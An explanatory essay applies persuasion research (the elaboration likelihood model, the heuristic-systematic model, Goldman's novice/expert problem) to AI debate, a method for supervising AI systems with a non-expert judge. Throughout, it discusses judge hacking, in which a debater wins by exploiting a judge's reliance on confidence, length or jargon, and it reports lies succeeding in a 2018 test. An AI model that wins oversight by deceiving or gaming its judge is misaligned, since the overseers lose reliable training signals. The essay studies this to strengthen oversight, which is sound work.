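# Central and peripheral routes to persuasion when the judge of a debate lacks expertise

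## The two routes to persuasion and the judge of an AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Often the judge has no training in the subject and cannot check the arguments directly. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that people weigh arguments when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on surface features such as the speaker's credentials. If judges of AI debates do the same, a debater could win on surface features even if its answer is wrong.

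*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and described a hard case for it. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof fails and that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, contains the first mistake. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge has to decide who is right without knowing what most of the words mean. We can extend the example so that both debaters write clear prose, but Bob sounds surer of himself and his reply is twice as long.

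Researchers already run similar debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite claims about subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and the human judges had no expertise in the subject.

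### How an AI debate works

In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debate goes as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and may attack what the other has said.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
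5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win more often.

In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, so that someone has to defend the falsehood. Irving and colleagues did this in their own small test, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy and a system trained to play well would become honest.

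The verdict matters mostly as a training signal. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do, and the judge's decision serves as the score. People cannot judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of them. After training, the system can answer a user's question without a debate. A single random error by the judge therefore does little harm, but a judge who regularly favours longer replies teaches the system to write them, and the model that predicts her verdicts learns to favour them too. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Something like it occurred in the 2018 test, where the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8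 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels.

The scheme depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the premise holds, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They say that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

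The best reason for believing that debate favors the truth is that a liar must defend the entire lie, while the opponent can choose where to attack. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰, roughly a million, and the judge can test one number for primality but cannot test a million. Alice names a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-range counts must also be false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice has to split that count in turn, and Bob again picks a false part. After twenty halvings, a single number remains and the judge tests it. The judge needs to do only some arithmetic and one primality test. Alice's best opening is the true total, because Bob then has no winning reply.

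Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Let H be a judge who reads a question q and some statements and answers yes or no in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one system supplies a solution x for H to check, the reachable problems have the form ∃x H(q, x), which is the class NP. Two debaters taking turns produce

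∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on, until H says yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can convey to H the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

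The paper warns that this is an analogy. For the present subject, the size of the class matters less than the fact that the theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem. A real supervisor has to use the people available, and they may respond to much besides the content of the last statement.

Debate is supposed to help the untrained judge by steadily narrowing the disagreement. Irving told Quanta Magazine that successive arguments break a large question into smaller parts that someone can judge. In the dispute over the lemma, Alice and Bob might agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, while Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that this denial is inconsistent with what Alice has accepted, and give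 the win to Bob. Alice cannot switch to another objection, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are any good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open whether debate's premise holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) add that the premise concerns optimal debaters, whereas the strong human debaters in their study still made mistakes such as misreading the source text.

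### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (ELM) is a theory of how persuasive messages change people's minds. Its main quantity is elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments. In their example, the Secretary of the Treasury recommends a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules, while another backs the plan because he trusts the Secretary. Most people's elaboration falls somewhere between these two.

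How closely a person scrutinizes a message depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is the wish to think the message through, and it rises when the topic affects her or she feels responsible for the outcome. Ability covers whatever makes that thinking possible, such as knowledge of the subject, time, freedom from distraction, and a message she can understand. When both are high, persuasion takes the central route, through scrutiny of the arguments. When either is low, it takes the peripheral route, through peripheral cues, which are any features that can move someone without scrutiny of the arguments. The routes are the two ends of one scale, so a judge in the middle responds to both arguments and cues, and the cues count for relatively more as scrutiny falls.

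In the dispute over Lemma 23.8, a judge on the central route traces the argument between Alice and Bob to the step about the free functor and checks whether that step is valid. A judge on the peripheral route gives the win to Bob because he wrote more, cited a theorem by number and showed no hesitation. A third judge might check one step, fail to follow the next, and decide the rest by Bob's tone. She could write a sensible explanation of her verdict, and its readers might not be able to tell which part of the exchange persuaded her.

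Low motivation and low ability lead to the same behaviour, but they need different remedies. If the judge skims because she earns the same fee whatever she decides, a bonus for correct verdicts or a reminder to take care may get her to read closely. But if she has read every line three times and still doesn't know what a forgetful functor is, a bonus won't give her the knowledge she lacks. According to Petty and Cacioppo, a person with high motivation and low ability wants to process the arguments, does what processing she can, and may have to fall back on shortcuts.

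Debate researchers have the second kind of judge in mind. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's work on debate in late 2019, describe their aim as getting correct answers from experts for evaluators who are not experts. Paying judges to be accurate may not make up for their lack of expertise. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid judges extra for a correct verdict, but rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding still moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. However, the bonus was fifty cents on top of $4.50, so the judges may not have tried as hard as they could.

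Ability can change too. More time, a glossary, or a debater who explains the terms would raise it. The debate procedure is also meant to raise it, by reducing a proof the judge cannot read to an inference she can check.

Four cues matter most for AI debate:

- **Source** covers credentials and apparent expertise. In ordinary persuasion this is the standard cue. When the two debaters are copies of one model they have identical credentials, so the cue survives mainly in what they write: citations, technical vocabulary, appeals to authority.
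- **Fluency** is how easily the text reads. Two copies of a model start out about equal here as well, though training for wins could pull them apart.
- **Confidence** is how certain a debater sounds. It could work against honest debaters, since Irving and colleagues want them to admit ignorance when ignorance is warranted, and an admission of ignorance rarely sounds assured.
- **Length** includes the sheer number of arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo list among their cues. A word limit equalises the word count, but one side can still pack five weak points into the space where the other develops a single strong one.

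### Two common misreadings

Judgments made by the peripheral route can be reasonable. Petty and Cacioppo compare persuasion to a multiple-choice exam. A student who doesn't know the material, or doesn't care, may still answer by rules such as "option 'a' is seldom correct." The rules can be plausible but wrong, yet his answers are not random or necessarily foolish. Some cues can work very well. An amateur watching two Go professionals cannot evaluate their moves, but she can see who won, and the winner is probably the stronger player. Irving and colleagues use this example as an analogy for the judge of a debate.

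Even the reasoning that debate asks of its judges is partly peripheral in this sense. Petty and Cacioppo mention a listener who believes a speaker because the speaker seems to be arguing against his own interests. That takes thought, but they class it as peripheral because the listener has not examined the arguments. The judge in the functor example does something similar when she accepts the three agreed premises. She cannot check them, so she relies on the fact that Alice, who would gain by disputing them, did not.

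The central route can also lead to a wrong answer. The student who studied hard relates each question to what he knows, but he can still reason badly or remember the wrong thing. Petty and Cacioppo expect only that he will be right more often than the student who guesses. Careful thought can also be one-sided, when a person's existing beliefs make her better at finding support for one answer. And a judge who goes through an argument line by line may miss a flaw that a clever debater has hidden in it, and so reach a false verdict by the central route.

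Petty and Cacioppo wrote about attitudes, meaning a person's general evaluations of people, objects and issues, and they accepted Festinger's point that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense. The judge's question of whether the lemma follows, however, has a correct answer. The ELM offers an account of what persuades the judge, but how often that leads her to the right answer has to be measured separately. For a cue, this frequency is its cue validity. The theory is also disputed. Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, questioned whether the model, which lecturers still teach as a cornerstone of persuasion, remains valid for modern media.

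### The claims that the evidence must support

The worry that cues will corrupt AI debate amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. The judge cannot follow the argument at the point where the debaters disagree.
2. Cues therefore gain weight in her verdict.
3. The cues do not track the truth.
4. The opposing debater does not cancel them.

If all four hold, the verdict rewards something other than being right, and so does any training based on it. A rough formula shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a judge manages to follow the argument in a share e of debates, and in those picks the right side with probability a. In the rest she goes by a cue that favours the right side with probability v. Her accuracy is then

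e × a + (1 − e) × v

Suppose a judge can follow the arguments in 30% of debates and decides 90% of those correctly. In the rest, she relies on a peripheral cue. If the cue favours the true side half the time, she is right in 62% of all debates. If it favours the true side 70% of the time, she is right in 76%. If it does so only 30% of the time, she is right in 48%, slightly worse than if she had tossed a coin in every debate. This example simplifies by assigning each debate to one route, whereas elaboration varies by degree within a single debate.

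A confused judge, then, does damage only when she reaches a verdict based on a cue that misleads her. She can instead say that she cannot tell, and the designers can then discard the debate. Irving and colleagues regard such an honest admission as harmless.

Whether cues track truth probably depends on how hard they are to produce. A medical degree is informative partly because it takes years to earn. A language model can easily add an assured tone or an extra paragraph to either side of a question, so we might guess that confidence and length are less informative in AI debates than they are among people, but this still needs to be measured.

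The opponent can help in two ways, and the second is better. He can match the cue, answering length with length and confidence with confidence. The cue then becomes useless to the judge, who has to guess wherever she could not follow the argument, so v moves only as far as one half. Or he can expose the trick, or explain the disputed step well enough for her to check it, which raises e. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, which takes some of the ability she lacked. There are signs that it can still work. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser with no opponent produced no gain. The ELM gives limited guidance on whether an opponent helps, because Petty and Cacioppo built it around a person who receives one persuasive message, and the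 judge of a debate receives two, each written to counter the other.

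## What the theories predict when a judge cannot follow the argument

The theories that apply most directly to a judge who tries hard and still cannot follow the argument are the ELM, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (HSM), and the unimodel, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed as a rival to both in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. All three predict that she will rely on cues, but they differ on why, and so on what a debate designer could do to help her.

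### One variable in several roles

In the ELM, no variable is inherently a peripheral cue, including credentials, fluency, confidence and length. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, a variable can persuade by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much a person thinks or which way her thoughts lean. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement in which a couple ride through mountains above a list of twenty reasons why Calboros are best. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar reads the list as twenty arguments. A teenager who doesn't smoke may skip it but briefly like the brand more because there seem to be so many reasons. The mountains are a pleasant backdrop to an older nonsmoker, but to a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, they bear directly on why he smokes.

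In the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), the role of a speaker's attractiveness depends on how much the audience is thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson, who criticize the model, summarize its position. If the audience is barely thinking, the speaker's looks are a cue. If it is thinking hard and she is advertising a beauty product, her looks are an argument, because the product may have contributed to them. In between, her looks affect whether people listen closely. Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher found this last effect in 1983. People read messages from a socially attractive source more carefully, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

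Bob's confidence in the dispute over Lemma 23.8 could play most of these roles. Suppose he writes that the lemma is trivial. If the judge takes his word because he sounds sure, his confidence is a cue. If it leads her to read his next, half-clear sentence more charitably, it has biased her thinking. If she already suspects a gap at that step, she may find his certainty odd and go back over it. His confidence has then made her think more, which hurts him if the lemma fails.

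Bias can also come from the judge. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who don't mind which bank turns out to be best, with parents wondering whether their children are delinquents, who hope the answer is no. Like the couple, a paid judge of a dispute about functors has no preferred answer, but a judge of a debate about gun control may have one.

The ELM predicts that a motivated novice will fall back on cues, but it is less clear whether effort alone gives her some protection. Kruglanski and Thompson review several explanations that Petty offered in 1994 for why cues lose force when people think hard. One is that thinking about the arguments may crowd the cue out of mind. If so, a novice who pores over every line might forget Bob's tone even though she never understands the lemma. Others are that the arguments may undermine the cue, or that people may discount it because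 they have come to trust their own reading of the arguments. Both of these would help her only if she understood something.

The ELM also predicts that attitudes formed from cues fade sooner and give way more easily to a counter-message. In a debate, the counter-message comes immediately. If Bob gains a lead by sounding sure, Alice should therefore be able to reverse it easily, perhaps just by sounding sure herself, whereas the judge should hold on to a point she has checked herself. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same transcript again a week later and seeing whether verdicts that rested on cues change more often.

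### Whether any result could refute the ELM

The elaboration likelihood model allows confidence to help, hurt or do nothing, which leaves it open to the criticism that it is too flexible to falsify easily. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists this among the standard criticisms.

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model to solve much the same problem. By their account, earlier research had found that nearly every variable increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest, and nobody could predict which would happen. In *Intricacies of the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (1986), they accept that some variables affect processing under certain conditions and act as cues under others. They argue that the level of elaboration limits which role a variable can take, and that an experimenter can set this level beforehand, for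 instance by distracting people or by telling them that a proposed policy will affect them.

The experimenter can tell the roles apart by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones. A variable that acts as a cue shifts both groups' attitudes by about the same amount. A variable that makes people think more widens the difference between the groups, as attractiveness did in the 1983 study. A variable that biases thinking changes the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts that people report.

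This is a good reply where experimenters set elaboration in advance, but it is weaker for AI debate, where they usually don't. If the more confident debater wins, a researcher can call confidence a cue, and if he loses, she can say that his confidence prompted scrutiny. The judges who matter here also understand only some of the exchange, and the ELM allows confidence the most roles at once at that middle level. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how well each judge can follow the subject, say with a short exam, and commit to the prediction that a debater's confidence sways judges less as their exam scores rise. If it swayed the high scorers just as much, that would count against the ELM.

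### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken's HSM distinguishes systematic processing, in which a person examines all the information relevant to her judgment, from heuristic processing, in which she applies a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". The ELM makes a similar distinction, but the two models differ over how the processes combine. In the ELM, cues have less influence as a person scrutinizes the argument more, whereas in the HSM both kinds of processing can occur together, and more of one need not mean less of the other.

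According to the HSM's sufficiency principle, a person works at a question until she is as confident as she wants to be. If a familiar rule doesn't make her confident enough, she turns to the arguments. Being responsible for the outcome makes her want more confidence, so she does more work.

A motivated judge without expertise gets stuck, because neither the rule of thumb nor reading the proof makes her as sure as she wants to be. She can live with the doubt or look for more cues. Chaiken and her colleagues argued in 1989 that when a topic matters to people, they may search their memory and the situation harder for rules and cues. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 experiment by Sorrentino and colleagues that is consistent with this. Among people with a strong orientation towards certainty, a source's expertise had more influence when the topic was personally relevant.

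The two models predict different effects of paying judges for accuracy. In the elaboration likelihood model, extra motivation goes into reading the arguments, and at worst the novice's extra effort doesn't help. In the heuristic-systematic model, it could also make her rely more on cues, so a bigger bonus could make her verdicts worse when the cues mislead. An experiment that varied the bonus and kept the debates the same could distinguish the two models.

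Chaiken and her colleagues proposed three hypotheses about what happens when a person uses cues and arguments together:

- **Attenuation.** What she finds in the arguments contradicts the cue and weakens its effect.
- **Additivity.** The cue and the arguments each contribute to her verdict.
- **Bias.** The cue changes how she reads the arguments, so that the same paragraph seems better reasoned when an expert has signed it.

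Attenuation should give a novice judge little protection, except when a debater makes a mistake that anyone can see, because she has to understand an argument before it can contradict a cue. Bias should be her main problem, because an argument she half understands is ambiguous to her, even if a specialist would find it clear, and a cue can settle what she takes an ambiguous argument to mean (Chaiken and Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with deliberately ambiguous messages). She could then sincerely report that she had decided on the arguments.

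Additivity is hard to observe. Most experiments had found attenuation, which Chaiken and her colleagues attributed partly to the usual design. That design crosses strong and weak arguments with expert and inexpert sources, so the cue contradicts the arguments in half of the combinations. They recommended adding groups who receive no cue, which would make it easier to see a cue add to the effect of arguments that point the same way.

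### The unimodel

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that persuasion involves only one process. Suppose Dr. Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should prohibit it. One listener accepts the conclusion because he already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be illegal. Another has no view about ozone but accepts the conclusion because he believes that experts are right and knows that Smith is an expert. Dual-process theories put these listeners on different routes. In the unimodel, both apply an if-then rule they already believe to a fact they have just learned. On this view, evidence is any fact that such a rule connects to the conclusion.

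On this view, cues and arguments differ only in subject matter. Both vary in the properties that affect persuasion: how relevant the evidence seems, how long or complicated it is, how readily the rule behind it comes to mind, and when it appears in the exchange. A cue can therefore be more complicated than an argument. When people have little motivation or attention to spare, only simple evidence influences them, whether it is a cue or an argument.

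Kruglanski and Thompson split ability into capacity and capability. Capacity is attention and energy, which fatigue and distraction reduce. Capability is the stock of rules a person can apply. A physician who diagnoses a slipped disk from a scan needs to know which pattern indicates one, and rest would not give that knowledge to someone who lacks it. The motivated novice has plenty of capacity but almost no capability in the subject of the debate. She does have many rules about people, such as that someone who contradicts himself is probably wrong and someone who hesitates probably isn't sure, so she reasons from those.

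Unlike the usual reading of the ELM, the unimodel implies that a complicated cue should fail with a novice judge. If the evidence of a debater's reliability were forty pages of past results that she had to analyse herself, she might get no further with it than with the proof. The unimodel also implies that a short argument should succeed with her, even in a technical subject, if it rests on a rule that she already holds. Debate is meant to achieve this by narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle one step. But a false point that takes one line to make can beat a correct answer that takes a page, even when the debaters are equally fluent and confident, so equalising the usual cues would not be enough to prevent this.

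The unimodel proposal drew fifteen commentaries, including some from Petty's and Chaiken's groups, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) replied to them together in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. A later comparison, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, favors the ELM. It finds nothing that the unimodel explains and the ELM cannot, and holds that distinguishing two processes helps in understanding when and how attitudes change. The dispute matters little for the judge of a debate, because both camps expect her to decide on whatever information she can process.

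### An illustration with numbers

The effect of a cue on experts and novices is easier to see in a small calculation. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a judge picks the true side whenever

argument signal + b × cue gap > 0

The argument signal is how far the arguments, as this judge understands them, favour the true side. It is normally distributed across debates, with a mean of 0.84. The cue gap is the true side's level of some cue, such as confidence, minus the false side's level. The weight b is how much the cue influences the judge.

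An expert and a novice read the same debates, so the average signal is 0.84 for both. But the novice misreads more, so her signal has a standard deviation (the noise) of 3 and the expert's has a standard deviation of 1. The novice also gives the cue a weight of 1, and the expert gives it 0.2. Their accuracy is then as follows:

| Cue gap | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in favour of the true side | 87% | 78% |
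| None | 80% | 61% |
| 1.5 in favour of the false side | 71% | 41% |

The novice's 41% comes from subtracting the cue gap of 1.5 from 0.84, which leaves an average of −0.66. That is 0.22 standard deviations below zero, and a normal variable with that average is above zero 41% of the time. Even with no cue gap, lack of understanding lowers the novice's accuracy by 19 points from the expert's 80%, and a misleading cue lowers it by another 20. A gap of 0.84 in favour of the false side would be enough to bring her accuracy down to 50%. The gap would have to reach 4.2 to do the same to the expert.

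If both debaters become more confident by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, and neither does any judge's accuracy. This is true however large b is, so even a judge who is strongly swayed by confidence is not misled by it when the debaters sound equally sure. A judge who hears only a single adviser lacks this protection, because there is no opponent's confidence to subtract.

The cancelling works only while the variable acts as a cue. If both debaters fill their turns with jargon, the gap in jargon is still zero, but the novice understands less. If her noise doubles from 3 to 6, her accuracy drops from 61% to 56%. In the ELM's terms, the jargon has reduced her ability to think about the arguments, and matching the debaters' jargon doesn't restore it.

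The effect of the gap also depends on whether it consistently favours the true side or the false side. If a gap of 1.5 favours each side in half of the debates, the novice judges correctly about 60% of the time, one percentage point less than with no gap.

### Whether it is reasonable to rely on cues

In the illustration, the cue helps the novice if it favours the true side in more than about 53% of debates. This threshold is low because she has so little other information.

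How much weight should she give it? Let v again be the probability that the cue favours the true side, and assume that true and false answers are equally likely to come from either debater. By Bayes' rule, the ideal value of b × cue gap, in the direction the cue points, is

(noise² / 1.68) × ln(v / (1 − v))

where 1.68 is twice the average signal. The noise enters as a square, so a judge with three times the noise should give the same cue nine times the weight. The novice's weight of 1 is about right if a gap of 1.5 favours the true side 57% of the time. So when people who cannot follow an argument lean harder on cues, as the ELM predicts, they are doing roughly what good statistical reasoning recommends. The recommendation depends on v, however. If v is below one half, the logarithm is negative, and the novice ought to vote against the side with more of the cue.

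A judge who doesn't know the subject may not know v either. Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, argues that this defeats most attempts by laypeople to choose between experts. He asks the reader to imagine two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and who remain unconvinced after hearing each other's reasons. About twelve people who are not mathematicians then listen to both groups and decide. Hardly anyone would choose this method to check the proof, yet Brewer thinks that courts come disturbingly close to it when they ask juries to evaluate conflicting scientific testimony. Judge Learned Hand raised the difficulty in 1901, as *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts. He asked how jurors could judge between two experts when the court needs experts only because the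 jurors are incompetent in the subject.

According to Brewer, lay judges and jurors choose between experts by credentials, reputation and demeanor, and such choices are "epistemically arbitrary". To avoid this, a person would have to understand the cognitive aims and methods of science, which jurors generally don't. Verdicts that depend heavily on scientific testimony are therefore often legally unjustified as well, and violate a norm he calls intellectual due process.

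A judgment can be arbitrary in this sense without being random. A juror who always believes the expert with the better degree might be right most of the time and still have no good reason for trusting degrees. A court owes the losing party a good reason, so Brewer's objection has force there even if the juror is usually right. A verdict used as a training signal only needs to be right often enough, with no bias that a debater could learn, and that depends on v, not on whether the judge could defend her choice.

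### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Brewer about laypeople's reasons. He asks whether a novice can, without becoming an expert, have good grounds for trusting one of two disagreeing experts over the other. Some philosophers hold that anyone may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is a reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle cannot help here, because the experts contradict each other and the novice cannot believe both.

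Alvin Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine, from exoteric ones, whose truth she may be able to determine. A statement can be esoteric because she doesn't know the words, or because she understands it but has no way to check it. Most of the important steps in an expert's argument are esoteric to her, and even if she accepts them, she may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion.

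An argument can justify a novice's belief in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers from how well the experts argued that one of them probably knows more, so that expert's conclusion is probably correct. Goldman's example is an expert who has an apparent rebuttal to everything her opponent offers, while her own evidence goes unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but superior knowledge would explain the pattern, so she has some reason to trust this expert. Goldman treats quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

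The ELM would class much of this indirect reasoning as peripheral, but Goldman calls it a possible source of justification, though a delicate one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, describes two broad approaches for a novice, assessing the issue herself or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" because training gives the experts a large advantage, and notes that Goldman and his successors chose the second. AI debate combines the two. The judge trusts the debaters wherever they agree and assesses only the step still in dispute, which works if that step is exoteric, meaning that a novice can judge whether it is true.

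### When both debaters are copies of one model

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might favour one expert: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. Most of this evidence is lost when the debaters are two copies of one language model assigned opposite answers.

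The judge first loses credentials and outside appraisals as cues, since they are the same for both copies. Both copies also have the same interest in winning, so their interests don't help the judge choose between them. Between people, a difference in interests can be informative. Goldman cites a study of cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Between the copies, the most the judge has left is an occasional concession, like Alice's in the functor example.

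Agreement from others fails for a reason that Goldman worked out with probabilities. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The combined strength of their evidence is the ratio of how likely their agreement is if H is true to how likely it is if H is false. He splits it into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

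If Y slavishly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether or not X is right. The factor for Y is then 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The factor is also 1 for a less reliable follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong.

Polling a thousand more copies of the model therefore gives the judge more evidence only if a copy is more likely to agree with a correct answer than with an incorrect one. That could be true when mistakes come from chance in generating the text, because another copy may not repeat them, but not when the copies share a false belief from their training. The same formula applies to the debaters' own assertions. If an experimenter assigns Alice to argue that the proof fails, she will claim that it fails whether or not it does, so her claim is no evidence that the proof is wrong.

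A judge can still get direct justification from the arguments wherever the debate reaches a step that the judge can check. Indirect justification works differently when the debaters are copies of each other. Goldman's novice infers greater expertise from a better performance, and truth from expertise, but copies have equal expertise. If Bob argues better than Alice, one possible explanation is that the truth is easier to defend, in which case his performance still counts in favour of his answer. Irving and colleagues built debate on that premise, so a judge who reasons this way assumes what debate experiments are supposed to establish. Bob may instead have been lucky, or his answer may be a falsehood that happens to be easy to argue for.

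Language models also weaken Goldman's sign of a good performance, which depends on one expert having no reply. A model can produce something that looks like a rebuttal to any point, so a novice who counts unanswered points may find none on either side and have only quickness, polish and assurance to judge by. Goldman reports Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanor itself, as there was among the sophists and is now among expert witnesses. Training a debater to win verdicts creates such a market if the judges reward demeanor.

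That leaves track records, which Goldman considers perhaps the novice's best source. He notes that a novice can check them because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A novice who sees a forecaster get many such questions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster knows something.

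The two copies share a single record, so the judge can't use it to decide which of them to believe. But designers can keep a record for each cue. They can run debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and count how often the longer reply, or the more confident one, came from the true side. This gives an estimate of v, which a novice could use to decide how far to trust length or confidence on questions of that kind. The estimate might not hold for questions that nobody can answer yet, which are the ones people most want debate for.

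## Attitude experiments on argument quality and source

By 1980 psychologists had several models of how people change their minds by weighing arguments. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), they then asked whether people sometimes change their minds with much less effort. In the usual experiment, participants receive a single message, and the experimenters vary the quality of its arguments, its source, and how much reason participants have to care. A few experiments vary how well participants can understand the message, which is closer to the situation of a debate judge who lacks expertise.

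### The exam experiment of 1981

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, recruited 145 University of Missouri undergraduates for extra credit in an introductory psychology course. Each student sat in a cubicle and listened over headphones to a recorded argument that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. The experimenters said that the new chancellor had asked for policy proposals, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the recordings for a campus radio station. The same man read every version.

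Half of the students read that changes would take effect the following year, so the exam could apply to them. The other half read that changes would come in ten years. Half were told that the proposal came from a class at a local high school, and half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a professor of education at Princeton. Half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. The strong version used statistics and other data, including evidence that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

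Both versions of the message had eight arguments and were equally long. Chaiken (1980) had run a similar experiment in which the better message contained more arguments, and Petty and colleagues objected that a listener could notice the larger number without thinking about any of the arguments.

Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal. The table gives their average attitudes in standard deviations, where zero is the average for everyone in the study. A control group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

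| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments improved their attitudes by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the expert source by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments improved them by about 0.3 and the expert source by about 0.7.

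The conditions that matter most for debate are those in which an expert source gives weak arguments or a non-expert source gives strong ones. When the exam was ten years away, the commission's weak arguments were slightly more persuasive than the high school class's strong ones (0.25 against −0.12), although that difference could be due to chance. When the exam was a year away, the class's strong arguments were more persuasive by a full standard deviation.

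The result for arguments is more secure than the result for the source. The test of whether relevance changed the influence of the source gave a statistic of 3.92, and about 3.91 was needed for significance at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly as large as this estimate, a repeat with the same number of students would reach significance only about half the time. Only the students who heard strong arguments about an imminent exam were significantly more favourable than the control group, who had heard nothing. Petty and colleagues suggest that, among students with little at stake, some of the change in attitude came from rejecting the high school class.

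The quality of the arguments affected how expert the author seemed more than twice as much as the stated credentials did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when the report came from the commission and 5.7 when it came from the high school class. The ratings were 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. A judge can therefore come to see one debater as the expert from the text alone, even when both debaters are copies of one model.

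The students also listed every argument they could remember. Those with more at stake remembered no more than the others, and students who remembered more were no more persuaded. Petty and colleagues concluded that the quality of the arguments changed attitudes through how people evaluated the arguments, and that memory had little to do with it. A debate designer who wants to know whether a judge followed the arguments therefore shouldn't rely on a quiz about what each debater said.

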